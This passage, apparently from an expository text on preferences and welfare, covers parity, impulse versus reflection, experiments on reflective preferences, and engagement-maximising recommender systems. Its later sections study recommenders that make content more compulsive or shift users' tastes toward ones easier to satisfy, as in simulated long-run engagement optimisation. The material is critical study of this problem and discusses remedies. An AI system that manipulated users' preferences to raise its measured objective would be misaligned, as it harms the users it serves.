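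Chang believes that some options are *on a par*, meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equal. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), she supports this by comparing the creativity of Mozart, Michelangelo and Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi. We can imagine a row of sculptors from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the one before. If such a slight difference can't make a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart incomparable with him, then Mozart is comparable with everyone in the row, including Michelangelo. Yet he seems neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less, nor exactly as creative.

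This argument has the form of the puzzle about the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, yet eventually there is no heap. So one may doubt that small steps are always harmless. John Broome instead explains these as borderline cases of "better than", which he thinks is vague in the way that "bald" is. Chang replies that we can settle a borderline case of baldness arbitrarily and lose nothing, whereas a student who tossed a coin between law and music would feel that she had left something unresolved. That feeling is weak evidence, because she may have it only because a career matters much more than a word. But under all these explanations except simple ignorance, the student has no complete ranking for a utility function to represent.

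### What can represent her

One alternative is a set of utility functions. We say that the student prefers x to y only if every function in the set gives x the higher number. Suppose she scores each career for pay and for artistic satisfaction, and her score for a career is

w × pay + (1 − w) × satisfaction.

She has no exact view of how much pay matters, but w should be between 0.4 and 0.6. Each value of w gives a different function. The scores are linear in w, so comparing the careers at 0.4 and 0.6 is enough.

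| | Pay | Satisfaction | Score if w = 0.4 | Score if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarinet | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Law | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Law with a small raise | 8.2 | 4 | 5.68 | 6.52 |
| Law with a large raise | 11 | 4 | 6.8 | 8.2 |

The small raise improves the law job at both ends of the range, but law still ranks above the clarinet at one end and below it at the other, just as it did without the raise. Law ranks higher throughout the range only when the pay score passes 10. Most people likewise think that a little more money doesn't decide such a choice but that enough money would.

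The result is a *partial order*, a ranking without cycles that may leave some pairs unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention utilities that consist of several numbers or of an interval. With intervals alone, law would get 5.6 to 6.4 and law with a small raise would get 5.68 to 6.52. These intervals overlap, so comparing them would not show that the student prefers law with the raise, although she does at every value of w.

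Bernheim and Rangel's relation P* is also a partial order, but it leaves gaps only where a person's choices conflict. The student has to take one job or the other and will probably choose only once. An observer who sees her take up the clarinet will record a preference for it, and nothing she does will show him that he is wrong.

Economists have a standard argument that gaps in a ranking can leave a person worse off. The student might swap the better-paid law job for the clarinet, since neither is better, and then swap the clarinet for the original law job, since neither of those is better either. Both swaps were permissible, but she has lost the raise. She can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up. This policy requires her to remember what she gave up, and two people with the same job and the same offer may have to act differently because they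 gave up different options earlier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a rational agent need not have the complete and coherent preferences of expected utility theory. The policy at least shows that an incomplete ranking need not lead to loss.

### When impulse is the better guide

It is easy to know how to help the unwilling addict, because almost everyone sides with his considered view over his craving. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes, as his society has taught him, that Jim is Miss Watson's property and that helping him is stealing from her. He thinks it over, decides that he ought to turn Jim in, and sets off to do it. But when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't go through with it, and he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

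In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly denies that Huck was merely lucky in his impulses. In his time with Jim, Huck has seen that Jim hopes, worries and misses his family much as Huck does himself. Huck protects Jim because he responds to him as a person, which is a good moral reason even though Huck has no theory that would let him describe it as one. His feelings are better informed than his deliberation, which relies on what he learned from slaveholders.

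With more time and better information, Huck would probably have favoured Jim, and one could argue that this is his real reflective preference. But he did reflect, and more reflection on the same principles might only have made him more determined. We are confident about what he would conclude after ideal reflection largely because we already know that slavery is wrong. Anyone who has to work with the judgements people actually reach would have recorded that Huck wanted to turn Jim in.

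While Huck's case concerns what is right, another of Arpaly's examples concerns what is good for the person herself. Emily has always thought that she should take a doctorate in chemistry, and she still thinks so, but she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated as she works on it. Her feelings are a response to real evidence that the programme doesn't suit her, though she hasn't put that evidence together into an argument. One day she quits, on what seems to her to be a whim. By her own judgement she has acted irrationally, but Arpaly argues that she had better reasons for leaving than for staying. A planner who discounted her impulses in favour of her long-term plans would have kept her in the programme.

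A person's ideals can also come from pressure. Suppose a young man in a strict religious community is attracted to men and, after years of thought, wants not to be. In Frankfurt's terms, his desires have the same structure as the unwilling addict's, because he has a recurring desire and a second-order volition against it. A rule that gives priority to second-order volitions would treat his attraction as the addict's friends treat the craving. If a system asked him which desires he endorsed, he would answer clearly and sincerely.

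It helps to ask what each side of the conflict responds to. Emily would probably cheer up if she moved to work that suited her, and Huck would feel no urge to lie for a kidnapper, so both impulses vary with something that matters. The addict's craving doesn't depend on whether the drug is doing him any good. The same question applies to ideals. The young man might say that he would no longer want to change if his family and friends accepted him as he is, or that he still would, because of what he believes about God. These answers call for quite different responses from anyone who wants to help him, though his first-order and second-order preferences are the same in both cases.

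## Measuring what people endorse on reflection

A friend could find out in one conversation why the young man wants to change, but an economist studying what thousands of people endorse needs a method that works the same way for all of them, and a reason to trust the results over their ordinary choices. Some economists offer people a way to restrain themselves and see who takes it. Others show people that their choices conflict and let them choose again, ask them to weigh one part of life against another, or have them talk in groups before they state a value.

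### Paying to use less

People who are content with how much they scroll have no use for a limit on it, so Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, offered people limits and measured how they used them. The experiment ran from March to July 2020. They recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't hint at the topic, and the final sample was 1,933 people. An app recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

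A random 60% of participants could set a daily limit for each app on their phones, with changes taking effect the next day. When the time ran out, most of them had to wait to get more or couldn't get more at all. Separately, a random quarter of participants learned that a three-week bonus would start in three weeks. It would pay them $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of the six apps, or $2.50 for each hour they stayed off them.

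The limits reduced use of those apps by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks, or 16%. Nobody paid people to set limits, yet 78% still had limits that would bind in the last weeks of the study. When participants chose between keeping the limits for another three weeks and receiving various sums of money, 58% gave up at least some money to keep the limits. Neither a rational addict nor a naive person would do this. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep them.

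The bonus provides a second test of rational addiction. It cut use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted, by 19 in the three weeks after it ended and by 12 in the three weeks after that, so the apps seem to be habit-forming. Participants predicted this fairly accurately. A rational addict who expected this persistence would cut down before the bonus began, since a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. According to the researchers' model, the cut in that period would be about 16 minutes a day, but participants cut about 2.

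To work out how much use is due to self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues assume that in the moment, each hour on the apps seems to be worth γ dollars more than the person thought it was worth in advance. The bonus shows how strongly use responds to money. At $2.50 an hour, people cut 55.9 minutes, or 0.93 hours, a day, so cutting a full hour would take about $2.68. In the first three weeks the limits cut 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours. If the limits removed the temptation and did nothing else, then

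γ = 2.68 × 0.405 ≈ $1.09 an hour.

Those 24.3 minutes are only 16% of the original 153. The researchers get a higher figure by adding the effect of habit. From the way the bonus's effect faded, they estimate that an extra minute of daily use adds 0.34 minutes in the next three-week period, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, for a total of about 0.49. If r is the number of minutes a day that would disappear in the long run without temptation, then

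r = 24.3 + 0.49r,

which makes r about 48 minutes, or 31% of 153. In June 2026 The Hamilton Project (2026), a policy programme at Brookings, published a brief by the same researchers that still gives a figure of about one-third, based on the 2020 experiment.

So about half of the 31% comes directly from the experiment and the other half from the model of habit. Allcott and colleagues point out that if habit worked as they assume, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. The 31% could still be too low, because they assume that the limits removed all temptation, although many people could get round them. Most of the alternative assumptions they tried also gave larger estimates.

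The whole calculation also takes the person's earlier view as the standard, as the long-run criterion does. Some of the survey answers support that earlier view. People with limits or a bonus were less likely to report losing sleep because of their phones or using them mindlessly. The bonus also raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Neither treatment clearly changed people's happiness or satisfaction with life.

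Self-control problems can account for much of people's use but cost them little. The researchers roughly estimate the loss at half of γ times the hours cut, or about 22 cents a day. The loss is small because people place little value on many of the minutes they would give up. The estimate leaves out any effects that build up over years, which the experiment could not measure.

### Letting people correct themselves

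When Leonard Savage noticed that his choices between gambles broke one of his axioms, he changed the choices and wrote that he had corrected an error. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would do the same. They asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they would let various rules choose between gambles for them. One rule was that if you pick a gamble from a set of three, you should still pick it when one of the others is removed. The participants then chose between gambles themselves.

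Suppose someone accepts that rule. She chooses a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but without the $7 gamble, she chooses the chance of $6. The researchers show her the rule and both choices on one screen and explain the conflict. She can change her choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. Any of these decisions might determine her pay. If she changes her choices to fit the rule, the researchers infer that the original choices were a mistake, because she made the new ones with more information.

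About 85% of participants accepted each of the six rules in the study, but those who accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. When participants' choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. To check whether people would accept any rule, the researchers also offered reversed versions, such as one that picks r over p for someone who prefers p to q and q to r. Only about one in ten participants accepted these.

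| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing an unchosen option changes nothing | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity (no circles) | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence (mixing in a third gamble changes nothing) | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance (take the gamble with better chances throughout) | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Reversed rules, all six | 20% | 35% | 33% |

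Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a similar method with 596 Cornell students and imaginary retirement investments. They often presented the same gamble in two ways, for example as a 50% chance of a 50% chance of a prize and as a 25% chance of the prize. When a student chose differently in the two versions, the researchers asked whether it made sense for the choices to differ. Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, people made their inconsistent choices consistent 46% of the time. They changed choices that were already consistent only 1.9% of the time, so the question alone did not make them change their answers.

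Over the two sessions, the share of possible inconsistencies that these students committed fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. The exception was choosing differently between the same two gambles depending on whether they had turned down a sure payment to reach them, which some students did about as often at the end as at the start. The revisions made the students more consistent, but not clearly more or less cautious. A simple count suggests a small shift towards risk, while a statistical model of their choices showed no systematic change.

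Researchers disagree about how much of this is people correcting mistakes. In *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and repeated part of it with 451 people. They also found that people want to follow the rules, but found evidence that people regard their violations as mistakes for only the first two rules in the table. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when somebody points them out. That could explain why people who broke dominance in the original study usually left their choices unchanged, even though it was the most popular rule.

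A different team reached a less favourable conclusion by changing the presentation. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the reversed rules, which may have made the ordinary ones look good by comparison. They also let people revisit all their choices and displayed the gambles so that it was easy to see what each would pay in the same event:

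| Probability of the event | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%. The first is therefore better by the dominance rule. However, someone who takes it may end up with nothing and know that she could have had €30. If she takes the second to avoid that regret, she may stand by her choice after hearing about the rule.

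Herweg and colleagues call a violation of a rule intentional if the person keeps her choices and ends up rejecting the rule, and a mistake if she changes her choices and ends up accepting it. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. Intentional violations clearly outnumbered mistakes for all of their four rules except dominance. They also report that when Humphrey and Kruse confronted people with arguments against their own choices in 2024 and 2025, people often kept those choices.

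These results are compatible if people's second thoughts depend on what researchers have just pointed out to them. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out the rule, while Herweg and colleagues also make a reason for breaking it easy to see. Revision is good evidence of a mistake when somebody has multiplied two probabilities wrongly, but weaker evidence when she may have had a reason that the screen does not mention. Sen's polite guest breaks the first rule in the table because she takes the medium slice when there are three and the small one when there are two. If a researcher showed her only the rule and her choices, she might feel foolish and change her choices, even though she had not made a mistake.

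### Trading one part of life against another

Researchers can pay people according to the gambles they choose, but they can only ask people to imagine having slightly better health in return for a slightly less happy family. In a 2014 study, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot compiled a list of more than a hundred aspects of well-being and had about 4,600 Americans choose between imagined situations in which some aspects were better and others worse.

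The method infers from these choices how much each aspect matters. For small changes, one can approximate a person's view of a situation by multiplying the change in each aspect by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose a woman rates her life on scales from 0 to 100, and considers 2 more points of health as good as 3 more points of family happiness. A point of health then has 1.5 times the weight of a point of family happiness. If her health later falls by 4 points and her family's happiness rises by 5, the total changes by

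1.5 × (−4) + 1 × 5 = −1,

so on balance she is slightly worse off by her own weights. In the study, family, health, security, freedom and living by one's values had high weights, as did happiness and satisfaction with life.

The inference requires people to answer as they would really choose and to treat the aspects as separate. The second condition is hard to meet. If the woman assumes that better health would also make her family happier, her weight for health already includes part of the weight for family, and the index counts that part twice.

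The same line of research shows that people don't always choose what they expect to make them happiest. In a 2012 study, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones described two jobs. One paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and the other paid $140,000 but allowed only six. Most people said they would choose the job they expected to make them happier, but more people chose the better-paid job than expected to be happier in it. Across all the situations in the study, people's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices even after the researchers controlled for expected happiness.

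These choices were imaginary, but the team found a similar gap in a real decision. They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training posts to the national matching system. The students' rankings implied different trade-offs between features of the posts, such as prestige, than their predictions of how happy they would be. Their predictions of life satisfaction came closer to the rankings.

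If someone takes the $140,000 job and has correctly predicted how happy each job would make her, Kahneman's and Bernheim's approaches differ on whether she has chosen badly. The surveys can't settle this, but they show that a system built to maximise her predicted happiness would sometimes choose a job she would turn down.

### Talking before naming a price

Economists often use *contingent valuation* for things that have no market, such as the survival of a wetland. They describe the thing in a survey and ask people what they would pay for it. People may give these questions little thought. In a well-known study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seem to have put a price on the idea of saving birds, with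 little regard for how many would be saved.

*Deliberative valuation* gives people information and time for discussion before asking them what something is worth. In some versions, each person then states privately what she would pay. In others, the group acts as a jury and tries to agree on what the public should pay. Researchers treat the results as better informed than ordinary survey answers. This assumes that people changed their minds because of good reasons rather than group pressure.

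Discussion can lower or raise the value people place on something. Douglas MacMillan and colleagues reported in 2002 that people who discussed the conservation of wild geese in Scotland in group meetings offered less money for it than people interviewed individually. Perhaps the meetings gave them time to think about their budgets and other good causes. In the Solomon Islands, Jasper Kenter and colleagues found in 2011 that villagers were at first willing to trade off money against benefits they got from nature. After group discussion, they would not give up the most important benefits for any of the sums in the survey.

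Either change could be an improvement, but we have no independent measure of the right price to test either one against. The villagers' refusal resembles that of the woman who would not accept an insurance cheque as a substitute for her grandmother's camera. A survey that required everyone to name a price would have missed the villagers' refusal or recorded it as a very large number.

Jurors also answer a different question from respondents to a contingent valuation survey. They say what the public should pay to save a wetland, rather than what the wetland is worth to each of them. Of the two people who would each give $50, the one acting on principle may find the jury's question natural and the survey's odd. A jury's figure may therefore be higher than the total of individual offers because its members were thinking as citizens, not because they were better informed. Discussion also doesn't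 guarantee that people are right. If Huck's neighbours had formed a jury, they would probably have agreed to send Jim back.

### Respectable answers and lasting ones

People may say they want less screen time, or that they value family above status, partly because they like to appear sensible. Allcott and colleagues could compare the wish for less screen time with what people did. Participants set limits that would have cut their earlier phone use by 53 minutes a day. Use of the six main apps fell by only 22 minutes, mostly because people gave themselves extra time when they reached a limit, and about half of the time they saved went to other apps. Participants may have endorsed the 53-minute cut and failed to make it, or they may have set strict limits for show and wanted only the 22-minute cut.

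Participants may also have set limits to please the researchers. The surveys encouraged them to set limits that matched the screen time they had called ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the limits without this encouragement would have had a smaller effect. Only 5% of the people who took the first survey were already using an app to restrict their phone use. But participants who only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to keep their limits for six weeks after the last survey.

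In the revision experiments, a person who sees two of her choices side by side may suspect that she is supposed to make them match. The 1.9% figure from Cornell doesn't rule this out, because the students in that comparison had no conflict to remove. The reversed rules are a better check because they do produce conflicts, and in the laboratory people were much less willing to change their choices to fit them than to fit the original rules. But when Nielsen and Rehbeck tested the independence rule online with 500 people, participants changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with the rule and 31% of conflicts with its reverse. The online participants may have been paying less attention, but if so, much of their revising was not reflection.

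A common worry about surveys is that respondents have nothing at stake in their answers. The students at Cornell received $40.25 per session whatever they chose, while the participants in Ohio could win or lose money by revising their choices. Yet the two groups changed their choices to fit the rules at nearly the same rate, 46% and 47%. The tasks differed, so this is only weak evidence that money makes little difference to how people revise. It is even weaker evidence about the choice between health and a happy family, where people have more reason to give an answer that flatters them.

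If reflection brings out what a person really values, she should reach similar answers each time she does it. Cornell students' initial choices in two sessions matched 68.1% of the time, and their revised choices matched 72.2% of the time. That is a small improvement for up to two hours of work per session. The students also began the second session with more inconsistencies than they had at the end of the first.

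Some people may have formed new preferences while answering the questions. Of those who revised inconsistent choices, 45.7% said they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4% picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want" as their reason. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the rules, because they think reflection helped people understand their preferences. But the second answer fits equally well with Bernheim's suspicion that people form an overall judgement only when somebody asks for one. In that case, the later choice may still deserve more weight because the person gave it more thought, but it isn't a more accurate measure of a preference that already existed.

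### From answers to an objective

A system that maximises an objective needs a number for each action it might take, or at least a ranking of those actions. These methods differ in how much of that information they supply.

| Method | What it supplies | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Self-set limits | Minutes per app for each person, and an average dollar value for temptation | Whether to respect a limit that she keeps extending |
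| Revised choices | A ranking, with gaps where conflicts remain | Which conflicts to show her, and how to explain them |
| Stated trade-offs | Weights for aspects of life | Which aspects to include, and how to avoid counting them twice |
| Private offers after discussion | Sums of money, and some refusals | How to treat the refusals |
| Jury | A sum or a recommendation, with reasons | How the reasons apply to a new case |

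The value of temptation, $1.09 an hour, is an average over very different people. When Allcott and colleagues used the limits that people set to estimate how much each person was affected, the long-run effect of temptation was less than 10 minutes a day for 26% of participants and more than 100 for 13%. If a platform subtracted $1.09 from its estimate of what an hour is worth to each user, it would penalise hours that the first group is happy to spend and allow too many for the second. A system can avoid this problem by following each person's own limit as a rule, without converting it into dollars.

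Revised choices usually rank only the gambles a person has considered. To turn those choices into a number that also applies to new gambles, Benjamin and colleagues had to assume a formula for how people feel about risk. Revision improved the formula's fit, reducing the variance of the apparent errors by 70% over the two sessions. But revision can't make the formula fit someone who still cares about regret after thinking it over.

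The weights from stated trade-offs are closest to what a system needs, since it can use them directly to calculate a total and maximise it. But they describe small changes from the life a person has now. Suppose the woman's health is poor and her family is doing well, so she gives more weight to a point of health. A system that used these weights would keep trading her family's wellbeing for her health long after she considered her health good enough. It would need new weights from her as her life changed. If she had explained at the start that she wanted to be well enough to look after her children, a reader could have seen roughly where to stop.

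## Engagement as the objective of a recommender system

Social media companies seldom have an explanation like that. They have records of what each person clicked, how long she watched and when she left. Their *recommender systems*, the programs that choose which posts or videos she sees next, mostly use those records to predict what will keep her engaged. A company that makes engagement its objective assumes that people watch what they want to watch. Kleinberg and colleagues analyze what happens when this assumption is only partly true.

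### A session in two parts

In their model, a user watches one item after another. While her appetite lasts, each item is worth v to her forward-looking self and takes time that would be worth W to her elsewhere. After each item, she would still gain from another with probability q. On average she gains from 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) items, and each leaves her better off by v − W.

Once she has had enough she would like to leave, but impulse is faster than reflection. Each item has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self, and if it does, she watches the next one without considering whether to stop. So she watches another p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) items on average. She gets nothing from these and loses W on each. Adding the two parts together gives

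utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

Since she foresees this, she doesn't open the app if her utility would be negative.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. If p is 0, she watches 10 items and gets a utility of 10. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more compulsive. The last column shows her utility if sessions grew to the same length because the content held her interest for longer (a higher q, with p still at 0).

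| Items per session | p that produces this length | Her utility | Her utility if longer interest produces it instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 9 | 11 |
| 19 | 0.9 | 1 | 19 |
| 20 | 10/11 | 0 | 20 |

If p rises above 10/11, she quits.

The company sees only the column of session lengths. When it tries a new ranking and sessions grow from 10 items to 19, it can't tell whether her utility has nearly doubled or nearly vanished. Even a company that cares only about its users will, if it takes long sessions as a sign of happiness, keep making the content more compulsive until visits are worth nothing to her. If it then goes one step further, she will leave, even though every chart had been rising for months. A charity that wrote a browser plug-in to reorder her feed using the same records would make the same mistake, so changing the company's motives would not be enough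 to fix the problem.

### When engagement is a sound guide

Session length can be a misleading measure of a user's utility even when impulse plays no part. Suppose a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough, so that v falls to 1.4 and q rises to 0.95. The user now watches 20 items instead of 10, but her utility falls from 10 to 8.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in the model, the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best available content only if it has a higher p, or a higher q and a lower v. Engagement is therefore a sound guide when no content is very compulsive and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, suppose p never exceeds 0.05, v is always within 0.05 of 2, and sessions with the best content average 10 items. Maximising engagement then lowers the user's utility by at most about 1.1 units, out of about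 10.

Compulsive content can also be better. Suppose funnier videos are harder to stop watching but more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + 0.4p. With q at 0.9, the user's utility peaks at 11 when p is 0.5, compared with 10 for content with no pull. Up to that point, longer sessions mean a happier user. But a company that maximises session length will raise p to about 0.93, where her utility is again zero.

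A company can use the number of people who visit to help tell which side of the peak it is on. In a variation of the original example, the value of outside time is spread evenly between 0 and 2 across potential users.

| p | Items per session | Share of potential users who visit | Items watched per potential user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 91% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 53% | 10 |

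In this example, a company would choose the most compulsive content if it compared session lengths, but the least compulsive if it counted visitors. Total viewing would be the same either way, because the people who stay watch just enough extra to make up for those who leave.

Design changes offer further evidence. If many users leave as soon as the app suggests a break, they were probably staying on impulse. If autoplay lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, the gossip is probably more compulsive. Both inferences depend on a guess about how breaks and autoplay affect people, which the company can't get from its records.

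### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking selected for users with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both lists, mixed together in random order.

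Comparing Twitter's ranking with a newest-first list separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom people follow, since somebody with angry friends will see angry tweets under any ranking. Twitter's ranking selected angrier tweets than the newest-first list did, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 among political tweets. The tweets it selected were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt worse about the other political side.

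Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown. Users rated Twitter's choices slightly higher than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political choices lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so for political tweets, people's stated preferences conflicted with their behavior.

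Political tweets therefore look like the compulsive content in the model, but the audit did not measure whether users acted on impulse. A user might deliberately read an attack on her party to learn what opponents are saying, and still not want more tweets like it. She may also have answered the survey without much reflection, since it was long and she answered one question after another.

The researchers also tried a ranking that scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want more. They took the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets they had for her. These were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, almost entirely because the new ranking dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on her opponents were about as common as in Twitter's selection. When the researchers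 broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they got much less of it without showing people more from their own side.

Ranking by stated preferences therefore gave people more of what they asked for, some of which was one-sided. A larger pool might have contained civil tweets from opponents that people would have welcomed, since Twitter's engagement ranking had supplied about half of the twenty tweets in this one. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. People who feel worse about opponents after reading a tweet may not feel that way for long. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which followed people for up to three months, found that the ranking had no significant effect on how they felt about the parties.

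Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick emotional reactions, such as anger, are more frequent than considered ones and more alike from person to person. That makes them easier to predict, so a system trained on behaviour to predict engagement will model them best. She uses the term *functional misalignment* for the result, in which the system predicts what people do, as its designers intended, but what people do drifts away from what they want or need.

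Feedback makes this worse, because people can click only on what they see. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, in which listeners chose among songs by unknown artists and the site listed the most downloaded songs first. The same song could become a hit in one group of listeners and fail in another that started under identical conditions, and a song's quality was a poor predictor of its success. Lerman extends the argument to political polarisation and teenagers' mental health. Her paper has no new data, though, and she acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the harm to mental health.

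### Feeds that users describe in words

More recent experiments have tried to rank real feeds by something closer to people's values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people saw two versions of their own Twitter feed side by side. One used Twitter's engagement ranking, and the other ranked posts by how well they reflected a value the participant held strongly. Participants then judged which feed reflected that value more. This tests whether people can recognise the difference, which they must do to control such a ranking, but not whether they would be happier with it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes two experiments that changed feeds in real time. One let users re-rank posts along 78 dimensions, such as wisdom and usefulness, and the other reduced partisan hostility and anti-democratic content.

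*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that lets people describe in ordinary language what they want from YouTube Shorts, a feed of very short videos. A user might ask to see more scientific fun facts and to avoid video games. The extension lists the kinds of video each request covers, and when it is unclear whether a video fits, it asks her as she scrolls. If a user watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, it suggests avoiding them. It removes and inserts videos itself, and simulates viewing behaviour so that YouTube's own system will recommend what the user asked for.

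Fifteen people took part in a ten-day trial. Some had the full version, while the others could write preferences but had to remember to update and apply them. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed with the full version and 20.3% with the other version. Users of the full version revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the others did so 0.14 times. The two groups found their versions about equally easy to use.

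The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but the gap in revisions is striking, and it suggests that a settings page won't help people much if they forget it exists. Barua and colleagues note that people rarely use the controls platforms already offer, such as "not interested" buttons. Even with regular prompting, about half of the feed was not what people wanted.

Written preferences are more informative than clicks. A request for "facts about human culture" can apply to a video unlike any the user has watched, just as Ben's reason applied to the second bowl of chips. But Compass still depends on the user knowing what she wants, and the feed may already have influenced her wants.

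### Changing the tastes that the system measures

A system can raise engagement by finding what a user likes, or by changing her tastes toward something easier to supply. Suppose she gets 5 units of enjoyment a week from science videos and 2 from videos of people arguing, but would get 8 a week from the arguments after watching them for two weeks. A system that plans only one week ahead shows her science. A system that plans ten weeks ahead shows her arguments, because 2 + 2 + 8 × 8 = 68 is more than 10 × 5 = 50. Those ten weeks of arguments are worth only 20 by her original tastes.

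Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this incentive with simulated users. The users followed a model by Bernheim and others in which people partly choose tastes that will be easy to satisfy. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-run engagement. They then scored the items that users picked against the users' tastes at that moment, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

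| Recommender | Tastes at that moment | Initial tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system got the most engagement by giving people things they would originally have considered slightly worse than nothing. An engagement figure doesn't show this, because it always reflects people's tastes at the time. Even the short-sighted system moved people's tastes in the same direction, though less far.

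The last row shows a remedy, in which Carroll and colleagues gave the system credit for items that would also have suited the other two sets of tastes. Engagement fell by about 30%, but people's tastes stayed much closer to what they would have been. A company could not look up its users' real tastes as the researchers could, so the researchers also trained a model to estimate tastes from past choices. A recommender trained on those estimates did almost as well.

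The researchers designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes would be more predictable, which gave the system a reason to push people towards those tastes. The simulation therefore shows how the incentive works, but not how strong it is on any real platform. The penalty also doesn't distinguish good changes in taste from bad ones. If somebody comes to love opera after a month of hearing it, the penalty would apply even though the system helped her. The researchers call initial tastes a very crude standard, and a random feed is hardly a natural one, so somebody still has to decide which of a user's tastes should count.

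### Slowing down what people learn about themselves

A seller can also benefit from people's mistakes about their own tastes without changing those tastes. Suppose a subscriber to a video service thinks a drama is worth 6 to her and a documentary 3, when they are actually worth 4 and 5. The service offers her one of each for the evening. She expects a total of 9 and gets 9, so she has no reason to revise either estimate and keeps overpaying for dramas.

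Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model this with a consumer who has fixed tastes but doesn't know them. She estimates what each good is worth to her from how much she enjoyed the bundles she has tried, much as a statistician would fit a line to data. She learns fastest if she tries goods one at a time. If her errors about the goods in a bundle cancel out, as the subscriber's did, she learns nothing on average. Some bundles make her estimates worse. When an evening turns out better than she expected because of the documentary, she may give part of the credit to the drama and overrate it further.

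A seller who doesn't know a consumer's tastes can still slow her learning about them by offering the goods she has most often had together, since each such bundle mostly repeats what she already knows. In practice this looks like a preference for popular items, a bias that other researchers have documented in real recommender systems. Della Lena and colleagues suggest mixing in unfamiliar combinations to speed up learning. When they apply the model to a monopolist, the consumer's mistakes about her tastes never raise the total benefit to buyer and seller, and can leave both worse off.

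This problem affects surveys and written preferences as well as clicks. If the service asked the subscriber what she would like more of, she would sincerely say dramas.

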